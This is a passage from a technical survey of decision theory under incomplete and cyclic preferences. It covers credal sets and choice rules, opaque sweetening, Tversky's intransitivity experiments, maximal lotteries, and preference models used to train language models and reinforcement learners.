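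Lederman also develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and restricts independence. In it, the robot values a lottery at its average whenever it can rank every pair of the possible results. The toss between 9 on both scores and 3 on both is then as good as a sure 6 on both, and beats C, while the toss between A and B does not beat C. He proves that this is consistent with preferring any lottery that stochastically dominates another, which roughly means that it shifts probability towards better outcomes. But the theory gives no reason for independence to fail. Critics of independence who follow Allais appeal to aversion to risk, but they usually treat that aversion as optional, and here independence has to fail even for a robot that is neutral about risk. Lederman also has not found a simple formula for the resulting preferences, so they would be awkward to program.

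The remaining response is to conclude that preferences should be complete after all. Lederman thinks the puzzle is some evidence for this, but not much. The value of a route seems more basic than the value of a gamble on routes, and untidiness in the ranking of gambles may be only weak evidence about the ranking of routes.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears give an argument for completeness that needs no numerical scores. Two people will each become an artist or a banker, and neither life is better than the other. In the first lottery, a coin flip decides which of them becomes the artist and which the banker. In the second, heads makes both of them artists, with slightly better lives than the artist in the first lottery, and tails makes both of them bankers. The second lottery gives each person a better prospect, so it seems better overall. But if the two lives are incomparable, two artists or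 two bankers are plausibly incomparable with one of each. Then no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery is not better. The three draw different conclusions. Spears takes the result as an argument for completeness, Lederman rejects Negative Dominance, and Tarsney rejects the principle that a lottery with better prospects for everyone is better overall.

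## Choice functions under uncertainty

An agent can be unsure about probabilities as well as about trade-offs. A courier that has crossed a new bridge only a few times may know that the chance of a delay lies between 0.3 and 0.7, but have no reason to favour any one figure in that range. A credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, represents beliefs like these. Each option has an expected value under each distribution in the set, and the agent needs a rule for choosing when the best option depends on the distribution.

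### Three rules and three answers

Suppose the chance p of a coin landing heads is between 0.3 and 0.7, and an agent must take one of three options, whose payoffs are in units of utility:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | p | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| h | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Apart from the exact numbers, this example comes from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* (2010).

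Under maximality, the agent rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution. Here f is better than h when p is above 0.45 and worse when p is below 0.45. g is better than h only when p is below 0.55, and f is better than g only when p is above 0.5. No option is better than another throughout the range, so the agent keeps all three.

Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Option f is best when p is at least 0.5, and g when p is at most 0.5. At every value of p, one of them is worth at least 0.5, so h is never best and the agent rejects it.

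The worst-case rule, also called Γ-maximin, chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest expected values are 0.3 for f and g and 0.45 for h, so the agent chooses h, which is the only option that E-admissibility excludes.

The case for h weakens if the agent can toss a fair coin to decide between f and g. The toss has an expected value of 0.5 whatever p is, so it beats h under every distribution, and all three rules reject h. As with weighted sums of objectives, an option that is never best always loses to some lottery over the menu. If no probability distribution at all makes the option best, a theorem of David Pearce shows that some lottery does better in every state. Most software can generate random numbers, so this is a good reason for a robot to avoid h. However, a worst-case agent would have to stick to the result of its toss, because once the coin has selected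 f, the lowest expected value is 0.3 again and the agent would prefer h.

The worst-case rule ranks options completely, but it violates independence. It values both f and g at 0.3. Independence requires that mixing each of them half and half with g preserve the tie, but the rule values the mixture of f and g at 0.5 and the mixture of g with itself at 0.3.

### What pairwise preferences leave out

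An agent that uses E-admissibility may choose either option from any pair among f, g and h. Someone who recorded only its pairwise choices would find no preferences, and could not predict that it rejects h when all three are available. The fastest-or-safest rule for routes had the same feature. Levi concludes, as do Seidenfeld and colleagues, that a preference relation records too little of such an agent's attitudes. If software has only pairwise preferences, maximality is the cautious rule. According to *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017), it is the most conservative coherent choice function that agrees with those preferences, meaning that it rejects only the options that the preferences and coherence require it to reject.

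Different credal sets can also produce the same pairwise preferences. Suppose one agent considers every p from 0.3 to 0.7 possible, while another has consulted two experts and considers only 0.3 and 0.7. Expected values change linearly with p, so an option that beats another at both 0.3 and 0.7 also beats it at every value in between. The two agents therefore have the same pairwise preferences. But if they can choose between f, g and a sure payment of 0.55, the first agent may take the payment, which is best when p is 0.5. The second rejects it, because one expert values f at 0.7 and the other values g at 0.7.

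Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that choices from larger menus can reveal the whole credal set. To find out whether it contains p = 0.4, an observer can offer a sure 0.4, a bet that pays 1 on heads and a bet that pays 2/3 on tails. All three are worth 0.4 if p is 0.4. If p is higher, the bet on heads is worth more than the sure payment, and if p is lower, the bet on tails is worth more. The sure payment is therefore acceptable exactly when 0.4 is in the set. A similar menu exists for every distribution over finitely many states.

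Levi requires credal sets to be convex, meaning they contain every weighted average of their members. Seidenfeld and colleagues argue against this with a medical example. One treatment works only if the patient does not have a particular allergy, and another works only if the patient does. A third plan uses the first treatment on cloudy days and the second on sunny days, which reduces utility by 0.01. Two experts disagree about the chances of allergy and of sunshine, but both consider the weather irrelevant to the allergy.

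| Expected value | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for no allergy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Treatment for allergy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The first expert thinks that allergy and sunshine are both fairly unlikely, and the second thinks that both are fairly likely. Averaging their probabilities makes the two events correlated, so the weather seems to carry information about the patient. A convex credal set allows the doctor to base her decision on the weather. Using only the experts' own distributions rules this out, which seems right. Dropping convexity looks less attractive in the coin example, where the agent with two experts must turn down a sure 0.55 for a bet that one of them values at 0.3.

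### Axioms for coherent choice

Seidenfeld and colleagues call a choice function coherent if there is a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function, such that an option is acceptable exactly when it maximises expected utility for at least one pair. In their axioms, one set of options beats another if the agent rejects everything in the second when both are available. In words, the axioms are:

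1. The agent's choices satisfy contraction and the Aizerman condition, which on finite menus amount to path independence.
2. One set beats another exactly when it still does so after the agent mixes every option in both sets, in the same proportion, with the same third option.
3. If the agent would reject an option when every lottery over the menu is also available, it rejects the option when the lotteries are not available.
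4. If one set beats another at every step of two convergent sequences, then whatever beats the first limit beats the second, and whatever the second limit beats, the first beats too.
5. Improving an option in some states without worsening it in any never makes another rejected option acceptable. Removing an option doesn't either, if the menu still has one that is at least as good in every state.

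Every coherent choice function satisfies these axioms. The converse is almost true, except that the utilities in the representation may depend slightly on the state. Maximality violates the third axiom, because it keeps h but would reject h if the agent could also toss a coin between f and g. The worst-case rule violates the second axiom, a version of independence.

### Rebuilding choice from desirability

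Rejecting h from the full menu commits an agent to something on the menu being better than h, without committing it to f or to g in particular. *Interpreting, Axiomatising and Representing Coherent Choice Functions in Terms of Desirability* (De Bock and De Cooman, 2019) builds a theory on this observation. It treats options as quantities that one can add, subtract and scale, such as lists of payoffs in each state. An option is desirable if the agent strictly prefers it to the status quo, which pays 0 whatever happens. Preferring f to h then means that the swap f − h, which gains 0.55 on heads and loses 0.45 on tails, is desirable.

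An agent who calls an option set desirable is saying that at least one option in it is desirable, without saying which. By rejecting h, the agent says that the two swaps f − h and g − h form a desirable option set. A list of desirable options could not express this, because the agent does not regard either swap as desirable by itself.

De Bock and De Cooman assume that the status quo is not desirable, that every sure gain is, and that adding desirable options together or scaling them up or down gives another desirable option. They derive five axioms for desirable option sets:

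1. Removing the status quo from a desirable option set leaves a desirable option set.
2. The status quo alone is not a desirable option set.
3. A sure gain alone is a desirable option set.
4. Take two desirable option sets and combine each option in the first with each option in the second, using any non-negative weights that are not both zero. The results form a desirable option set.
5. Adding options to a desirable option set gives a desirable option set.

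The fourth axiom holds because each of the two sets contains a desirable option. The resulting set includes a combination of every pair, so it includes the combination of these two options, which is also desirable. The weights can differ between pairs.

Their main theorem is that a choice function satisfies these axioms if and only if some non-empty set of strict preference orders represents it. The agent rejects an option exactly when every order in the set ranks another option on the menu above it, but that other option can differ between orders. For example, f ranks above h when p = 0.6, and g ranks above h when p = 0.4. The orders are transitive but can be incomplete, and adding the same quantity to two options or scaling both by the same factor does not change their ranking. Maximality is the special case with only one order.

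The theorem doesn't mention probabilities. They appear once the choice function meets further conditions:

| Extra condition | What each preference order is based on |
|---|---|
| Totality: for any option except the status quo, the option and its reverse form a desirable option set | A complete ranking without ties |
| Mixing: removing options that are positive combinations of the others leaves a desirable option set | A list of probability distributions, with later ones breaking ties (if there are finitely many states) |
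| Archimedean condition: a desirable option set remains one after some small deduction from every option | The lowest expected value over a set of distributions |
| Mixing and the Archimedean condition | Expected value under one distribution |

The last row gives E-admissibility. The mixing condition alone excludes h. Half of the swap f − h plus half of the swap g − h pays 0.05 for certain, so it is desirable. The set containing this sure gain and the two swaps is therefore a desirable option set, and mixing lets us remove the sure gain from it. The remaining pair of swaps is still a desirable option set, so the agent rejects h without assigning any probability to heads.

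*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) replaces the Archimedean condition with a weaker one. The original condition excludes an agent who is sure only that a coin is unfair, because this agent's credal set contains probabilities of heads arbitrarily close to 0.5 but not 0.5 itself. The weaker condition and the mixing condition together again give E-admissibility. If mixing is replaced by the condition that an option is acceptable on a menu exactly when it is acceptable against each rival separately, the result is maximality. An agent that meets the weaker Archimedean condition can satisfy both mixing and this pairwise condition only if it maximises expected utility under a single distribution.

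Under the scaling assumption, an agent that would risk losing 1 to win 2 must also be willing to risk losing 1,000 to win 2,000 at the same odds. This is reasonable if the numbers are utilities, but not if they are amounts of money. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) develops a version of the theory without linear utility, mainly for choices between earlier and later rewards.

### Computing the choices

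A client will usually tell software about only a few of her choices. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) shows how to infer further choices from these. The method keeps every probability distribution that fits the rejections she has stated and applies E-admissibility to the resulting credal set.

Suppose she rejects a sure 0.55 when f and g are also available. Then either f or g must be worth more than 0.55, so p is either above 0.55 or below 0.45. The software checks both cases when the menu is f, g and a sure 0.52. The sure 0.52 is best only when p is between 0.48 and 0.52, which neither case allows, so the software rejects it.

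Each case is a set of linear inequalities, which standard linear programming can check. The difficulty is that there can be many cases, because each rejected option multiplies their number by the number of options that might have beaten it. Ten rejections with three possible winners each give 59,049 cases. If the client always says which option was better, there is only one case, so she is worth asking. *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (2020) gives an algorithm for coherent choice functions in general and ways to shorten the list of rejections beforehand.

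Even when the software already has a credal set, E-admissibility takes much more computation than maximality. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests finding the maximal options first and then solving one linear program for each. A robot short of time could stop after the first stage, at the risk of keeping options like h.

### Opaque sweetening

A different problem arises when the probabilities are exact but the agent cannot rank the prizes. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) introduced the best-known example, the puzzle of opaque sweetening. In Doody's version, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, you cannot rank a skiing holiday against a beach holiday, even if $20 is added to either. A fair coin has determined which holiday voucher is in which of two closed boxes, and the larger box also contains $20.

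| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

Both boxes give you an equal chance of each holiday, and the larger box adds $20, so it seems you should prefer the larger box. But however the coin landed, you do not prefer its contents to those of the regular box.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) describes this as a conflict between two principles. Stochastic dominance requires you to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. You must then prefer the larger box, as you must under any set of expected utility functions that all value the extra money. Statewise maximality allows you not to prefer a gamble if you don't prefer its outcome in any state,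 so you may have no preference between the boxes.

One argument for statewise maximality is that you may defer to a better-informed version of yourself. If you knew how the coin had landed, you would not prefer the larger box, so you need not prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that deference fails in similar cases. Suppose two boxes both contain a skiing voucher, and a coin toss has determined which of them also contains $20. If you knew the result, you would not be indifferent between the boxes, but you should be indifferent now. A defender of the argument has to explain why you may defer to your better-informed self when it would lack a preference, but not when it would lack indifference.

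A second argument is that you choose between gambles to get outcomes you prefer, and the larger box cannot give you an outcome you prefer to what is in the other box. Francis and Gustafsson respond that, on this reasoning, a state is neutral whenever you cannot rank its outcomes, so you should prefer any gamble that is better in one state and unranked in the others. They construct three gambles, each of which is better than the next in one of three states and unranked against it in the other two. The third compares to the first in the same way, so your preferences would form a cycle.

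Statewise maximality does not produce this cycle, because it only permits you to lack a preference. Francis and Gustafsson think the reasons for this permission also support the stricter rule. They say that Doody, in earlier work, accepts a permission of this kind but rejects the corresponding requirement.

One proposal is to compare gambles by the considerations that make outcomes attractive. In the holiday example, adventure favours the larger box if the coin landed heads and the regular box, equally strongly, if it landed tails. For rest, the pattern is reversed. These considerations cancel out, leaving only the $20, which favours the larger box. Critics can object that this weighs a gain under heads against a loss under tails. Doody notes that opponents of stochastic reasoning reject such comparisons between states because they care about how the two boxes compare in the actual state.

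The same approach leads Francis and Gustafsson to reject Negative Dominance, the axiom that forbids the courier from preferring a coin toss between A and B to C. They compare a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday to a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The first job is better than the average of the other two in both respects, so you might prefer it to the toss without preferring it to either possible result. Lederman argues that such a preference would be inexplicable, while Francis and Gustafsson explain it by the average salary and the average holiday. You don't have to take sides on this to prefer the larger box in the puzzle of the boxes. Skiing with $20 is better than skiing without it, so that preference is consistent with Negative Dominance.

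### The coin-flip argument

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for preferring the larger box. They assume transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets you ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. They also assume that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, you do not care which of them you get on heads and which on tails.

Imagine a third outcome, a week in bed with flu, that is worse than either holiday in every respect. Here are four gambles over three equally likely states:

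| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skiing | Beach | Flu |
| 2 | Flu | Beach | Skiing |
| 3 | Beach | Flu | Skiing |
| 4 | Beach | Skiing | Flu |

Each gamble differs from the next only in that flu and one of the holidays swap places between two equally likely states. Since both holidays are better than flu in every respect, you should be indifferent between neighbouring gambles and, by transitivity, between the first and the last. These two have the same outcome in state 3, so we can ignore that state. You therefore do not care whether you get skiing in state 1 and the beach in state 2 or the other way round.

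The same reasoning applies to heads and tails. Without the $20, you would be indifferent between the two boxes. The $20 makes the larger box better however the coin landed, so by transitivity you should prefer it to the regular one.

One objection is that the argument makes the two holidays comparable after all, since you could compare how much better each is than flu. Francis and Gustafsson answer that these improvements need not lie on a single scale. Another objection is that the assumption about heads and tails is nearly the conclusion. They reply that it covers only outcomes you can rank in every respect, and that the puzzle gives no reason to doubt it there. This is a good answer, because a defender of statewise maximality would otherwise accept every step in the table. The defender's best option is to deny transitivity or the sure-thing principle. Doody thinks defenders should reject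 transitivity, despite the risk of a money pump.

Doody also gives a case that is a problem for the other side. You can pay $2.50 for the larger box, or roll a die and get the regular box on a 1 and the larger box for free on any other number. On a 2 to 6, rolling leaves you $2.50 better off than paying. On a 1, you get the other holiday and less money, and you cannot rank this against what paying would have got you. Rolling is therefore never worse than paying and is better five times in six, so it is hard to believe that you are required to pay.

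Stochastic dominance alone does not require you to pay, because only rolling can give you a holiday with the full $20. But Doody derives the requirement from transitivity, dominance and a principle about gambles whose outcomes you can rank in every state. Under this principle, you should be indifferent between two such gambles if the expected advantages of each over the other are equal. The chances of each holiday are the same whether you pay or roll. Paying leaves you with $17.50 for certain, while rolling leaves you with an average of about $16.67. So if each extra dollar is worth the same to you, these premises require you to pay.

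A robot that faced this choice thousands of times, with a new coin and die each time, would have a practical reason to pay. It would end up with about the same mix of holidays as if it had always rolled, and about 83 cents more per round. An agent that faces the choice only once doesn't have this reason to pay.

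## Cyclic preferences

If an agent strictly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, all at the same time, and has no other options, none of the three is maximal. Some patterns only look like such a cycle. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar has intransitive indifference but no cycle of strict preferences, and the courier's coin tosses can produce cyclic choices even though its ranking has no cycle.

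### Where cycles come from

One source is majority comparison. Suppose a robot prefers whichever of two routes is better on at least two of these three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | x | y | z |
| Safety | z | x | y |
| Battery use | y | z | x |

A robot can have cyclic preferences if it compares routes by speed, safety and battery use and prefers whichever route is better on at least two of the three. It might prefer x to y because of speed and safety, y to z because of speed and battery use, and z to x because of safety and battery use. These preferences form a cycle even though the ranking on each criterion is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785 for elections, with three voters in place of the three criteria. It can also occur when a designer pools the preferences of many people, even if each person's ranking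 is transitive.

Cycles can also arise when an agent attends to different features in different comparisons. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes such a rule. Under a rule of this kind, the courier would prefer the faster route if the speeds differ by more than one point, and the safer route otherwise. Suppose three routes have speeds of 2, 3 and 4 and safety scores of 6, 4 and 2. The courier prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because they are safer, but it prefers the third to the first because the third is two points faster.

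This rule seems sensible if speed matters most but the robot cannot measure it precisely. If the coffee drinker used a second criterion to choose between cups that taste the same to her, her strict preferences could also form a cycle.

An agent can even get a cycle by always preferring the gamble that is more likely to pay more. Suppose three gambles each have three equally likely payoffs: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. Each pays 5 on average. But the first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, the second has the same chance of paying more than the third, and so does the third against the first. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that cycles could be the most common pattern in people's choices.

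### Tversky's experiment and its reanalysis

Tversky tested his rule with five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a sector of a disc, so small differences in chance were easy to ignore. He expected some people to compare neighbouring gambles by prize and those further apart by chance.

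From 18 Harvard students, he selected the eight who showed this pattern in a preliminary session. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. For six of the eight, the majority choices were intransitive. The first participant, for example, chose the gamble with the higher prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the one with the lower prize 85 per cent of the time when comparing the two extremes.

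Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that such majorities do not show that anyone's preferences are intransitive. They imagine an academic who always meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer to wherever she is teaching that day. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. This is Condorcet's pattern with days in place of voters, but her ranking on any given day is transitive.

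They therefore test instead whether the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x add up to more than 2. In any transitive ranking without ties, at most two of the statements "x is above y", "y is above z" and "z is above x" are true, so choices that come from a changing mixture of such rankings can't exceed this limit. The academic's probabilities add up to exactly 2. Suppose a colleague chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. The colleague's majority choices are transitive, but the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce them.

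Tversky's first participant chose the first gamble over the third 70 per cent of the time, the third over the fifth 60 per cent, and the fifth over the first 85 per cent. These add up to 2.15, which is above the limit of 2, but with only 20 choices per pair the excess could easily be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation for only one of the eight participants. They then ran a similar experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Again, only one person violated the condition significantly.

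This is good evidence that varying preferences can explain most of the apparent cycles, but it does not rule out true ones. In simulations, the test detected about 77 per cent of violations drawn at random, so it would miss some, especially mild ones. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications with models in which people compare gambles feature by feature. For six of Tversky's eight participants, the best-supported model predicts that their majority choices will be intransitive. For three of those six, there is also strong evidence against any mixture of transitive rankings. Earlier analyses of the replications had found such evidence for about a quarter of participants.

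Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choices to separate preferences from noise, and attributed a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations in two datasets to intransitive preferences. So some people probably have cyclic preferences, at least over gambles that researchers designed to produce them. Software that detects a cycle in a client's choices should still first check whether her circumstances changed between choices.

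### The top cycle and the maximal lottery

An agent with cyclic preferences needs a weaker criterion than maximality. One such criterion eliminates an option only if a chain of strict preferences leads to it from some other option and no chain leads back. If the agent strictly ranks every pair, the remaining options form the top cycle, the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. If there are no cycles, only the maximal options remain.

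However, the top cycle can be too large. Suppose the robot that compares routes by majority finds a fourth route, w, which ranks just below z on every criterion. Then w beats x on safety and battery use, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w. All four routes are in the cycle, so the robot may take w even though z is better on every criterion.

The other remedy is to choose at random, with probabilities that depend on how strongly each option beats the others. A maximal lottery is a lottery over the menu that no alternative beats on average. Suppose that in a large set of comparisons, x beats y with probability 0.6, y beats z with probability 0.7, and z beats x with probability 0.8. (These add up to 2.1, so they could not come from a mixture of transitive rankings.) The maximal lottery gives x a probability of 1/3, y 1/2 and z 1/6. If we count an option as having an even chance against itself,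 the lottery's average chances of winning are:

| Opponent | Chance that the lottery's result beats it |
|---|---|
| x | 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.5 |
| y | 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.5 |
| z | 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The lottery's probabilities follow from the margins, which are the winning probabilities minus one half: 0.1 for x over y, 0.2 for y over z and 0.3 for z over x. Against x, the lottery gains 0.3 whenever it selects z and loses 0.1 whenever it selects y, so it breaks even if y is three times as likely as z. Against y, it breaks even if x is twice as likely as z. The probabilities of x, y and z must therefore be in the ratio 2 to 3 to 1.

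A maximal lottery exists for every finite menu. In a game where two players each name an option and the winner receives the margin from the loser, neither player has an advantage, because the game is the same for both. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is therefore a way of randomising that never loses on average, and this is a maximal lottery. If one option beats all the others, the lottery selects it for certain. On the menu with w, if the margins are the differences in the number of criteria won, the lottery selects x, y and z with probability one third each and never selects w.

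However, the guarantee holds only before the draw. If the lottery selects x, then z is still better than x with probability 0.8, so the robot has to stick to the result. The lottery also violates the requirement that adding an option should never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. If only x and y are available, the robot always takes x, but when z is added, it takes y half the time.

Peter Fishburn, a decision theorist, developed a utility theory in 1982 that fits such choices. It replaces the utility of each option with a function φ(x, y) that measures how strongly the agent prefers x to y. The function is skew-symmetric, which means that φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). The agent prefers lottery p to lottery q when

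Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y) > 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes. This expression is linear in p and in q separately, which makes it bilinear. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). In that case, φ(x, z) must equal φ(x, y) + φ(y, z). If we use the margins as φ, the sum on the right is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, but φ(x, z) is −0.3, so no single utility function gives these margins.

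### Why a reward score cannot represent a cycle

Developers of language models often ask people which of two responses is better, fit a reward score r to these judgments, and train the model to produce responses with high scores. They usually fit the score with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a is preferred to b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). The log-odds of preferring a to b are then r(a) − r(b), so they must add up to zero around any cycle. In the example with x, y and z, they add up to about 2.6.

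A developer who fits the model anyway gets a misleading ranking. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best fit gives y and z the same score and x a lower one. It predicts that y beats x 60 per cent of the time, but x beats y 60 per cent of the time. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) make the general point in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that a single score mixes up the real hierarchy with the effects of cycles.

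Game-based methods learn directly from the preference probabilities. Munos and colleagues introduced one such method, Nash learning from human feedback. Its aim is a policy whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other policy (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*). Because a language model's policy already assigns probabilities to responses, this amounts to finding a maximal lottery for each prompt. Some methods also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which changes the solution.

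One such method repeatedly samples responses from the current model and makes each response more likely the more often it beats the others. In the example, if x, y and z start equally likely, y and z each win 53 per cent of the time and x wins 43 per cent, so y and z become more common. As z becomes more common, y wins more often because it beats z, and as y becomes more common, x wins more often because it beats y. The policy may keep cycling, but with small enough steps its average over time approaches the maximal lottery.

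### Separating the ranking from the cycle

These methods need a model that can predict cyclic preferences. The general preference model gives each response a vector v and scores a against b by v(a)ᵀ W v(b), where W is a skew-symmetric matrix. Swapping a and b therefore reverses the sign of the score. With two-dimensional vectors, we can picture the responses as points on a circle, where each point beats those in the half-circle ahead of it. Three evenly spaced points form a cycle, and with the simplest W, each beats the next about 70 per cent of the time.

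But no fourth point on the circle can beat all three, because no half-circle contains all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that representing a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it requires vectors of at least four numbers. It also proves that, for vectors of any length, some cycles have no such response.

Their own model adds the two approaches together. The score of a against b is r(a) − r(b) plus the vector term, so a response with a high enough r can beat every member of any cycle. The idea comes from a theorem that splits preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part that averages to zero for every option. Applied to the margins in the example, it gives:

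| Comparison | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| y over z | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| z over x | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The transitive part ranks y and z equally and x below them, as the Bradley–Terry fit did. The rest is a cycle in which each option beats the next by the same margin.

Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the model has to identify good responses among several. The table shows the best average accuracy for each kind, in per cent, with two base models:

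| Preference model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General preference model | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Combined model | 57.63 | 70.95 |

They also used the preference models to train language models, with a schedule that first emphasises the transitive part and gradually adds the cyclic part. With the Gemma preference model, this gave a win rate of 46.8 per cent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Standard game-based training gave 40.9 per cent with the Bradley–Terry model and 42.1 per cent with the general preference model.

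These results show that the combined model is useful, but they are weak evidence that human preferences are cyclic. The gains on RewardBench 2 are small and uneven, and the combined model did worse than Bradley–Terry on mathematics with Llama. A more flexible model might also do better for reasons unrelated to cycles. Huang and colleagues found that their vectors did not average to zero, as a clean separation of the ranking from the cycles requires, so the "cyclic" part may contain some of the ranking. A more direct test used artificial data with a cycle of three responses and a fourth that beat them all. The combined model learned to pick out the fourth response faster than the general preference model and ended up more accurate.

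### Markov decision contests

A robot usually makes a long series of choices, each of which affects its later options. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, in which the robot receives a numerical reward for each action it takes in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) replace the reward with a preference margin between any two state–action pairs, and call the resulting model a Markov decision contest. Preferences in this model can be cyclic. A Markov decision process is the special case in which the margin is the difference between the two pairs' rewards.

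One policy's average margin against another is found by drawing a state–action pair from each policy, according to how often that policy visits each pair in the long run, and averaging the margin between the two pairs. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a positive average margin against it, so an optimal policy is a maximal lottery over long-run behaviour.

A policy could depend on everything that has happened so far, which would be hard to store. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that the robot can do just as well with a stationary policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They assume that under any fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, the robot eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, wherever it starts. Suppose that under a complicated policy the robot spends 30 per cent of its time in some state, turning left for 20 per cent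 of the total time and right for 10 per cent. A stationary policy that turns left there with probability 2/3, and matches the complicated policy's proportions in every other state, has the same long-run frequencies. Policies are compared only by these frequencies, so the stationary policy does just as well. Unlike in the ordinary model, the best policy may have to randomise.

They also prove that a computer can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, so allowing cycles does not move the problem into a harder complexity class than ordinary Markov decision processes. The possible long-run frequencies are exactly those for which the robot enters each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the problem becomes a linear program. With 10 states and four actions, the program has 51 variables and 91 constraints. The obvious method instead treats each rule that assigns one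 action to each state as a separate strategy in a game, and in this case there are more than a million such rules.

Hedged Policy Iteration is an algorithm proposed for larger problems. In each round, it estimates how much each action would gain in the long run against the current policy's behaviour, and makes the better actions more likely. It returns a policy whose long-run frequencies are the average over all rounds. The bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

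Colaço Carr and colleagues tested the algorithm on 13 simulated robot tasks, most of them up to 2,048 steps long, against an earlier method by Swamy and colleagues. On the 11 standard tasks with ordinary rewards, the new algorithm learned significantly more efficiently in six and less efficiently in one. The other two tasks had cyclic preferences, and the new algorithm was more efficient on both. In one, a walking robot should prefer being high to being fast, being fast to being stable, and being stable to being high, so the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each. In the other, a robot arm should keep moving anticlockwise and reach outwards, so its fingertip traces a circle.

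Only two tasks had cycles, so most of this evidence is about learning over long periods. The framework also compares individual states rather than whole trips, so a courier's client who cares about the order of deliveries would have to include the deliveries already made in the description of each state.

### Should a designer correct the cycle?

One could object that a cycle is a mistake, and that a robot should correct it rather than find a way to act on it. Tversky's experiment gives this objection some support. When he explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it, so they might have wanted to change their answers. An agent with cyclic preferences may also be vulnerable to a money pump.

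The objection is right if the cycle comes from noise. Okahara and colleagues offer a way to correct for noise without assuming that all cycles are noise. Their model splits comparisons into a hierarchy and a cyclic part. It can attribute some of the cyclic part to known features of the pairs, and it shrinks the rest towards zero unless the data support it.

If one client's considered answers form a cycle, software can show her the three answers and ask whether she wants to revise any. If her preferences depend on circumstances, as the academic's do, the software should instead learn which ranking applies on which day. Averaging the academic's choices would give the three places the same score, although she has a clear favourite on any given day.

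When a cycle comes from pooling several people's preferences, it may not reflect a mistake, because each person's ranking can be transitive. A designer could still impose a ranking by overruling one of the majorities, but the data may not determine which one. In a cycle like the one with x, y and z, overruling the narrowest majority, x over y, makes y the winner, while choosing the highest Bradley–Terry score leaves y tied with z. The designer therefore needs a reason for choosing a particular correction, as well as a reason for wanting a ranking.

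## Sequences of choices and money pumps

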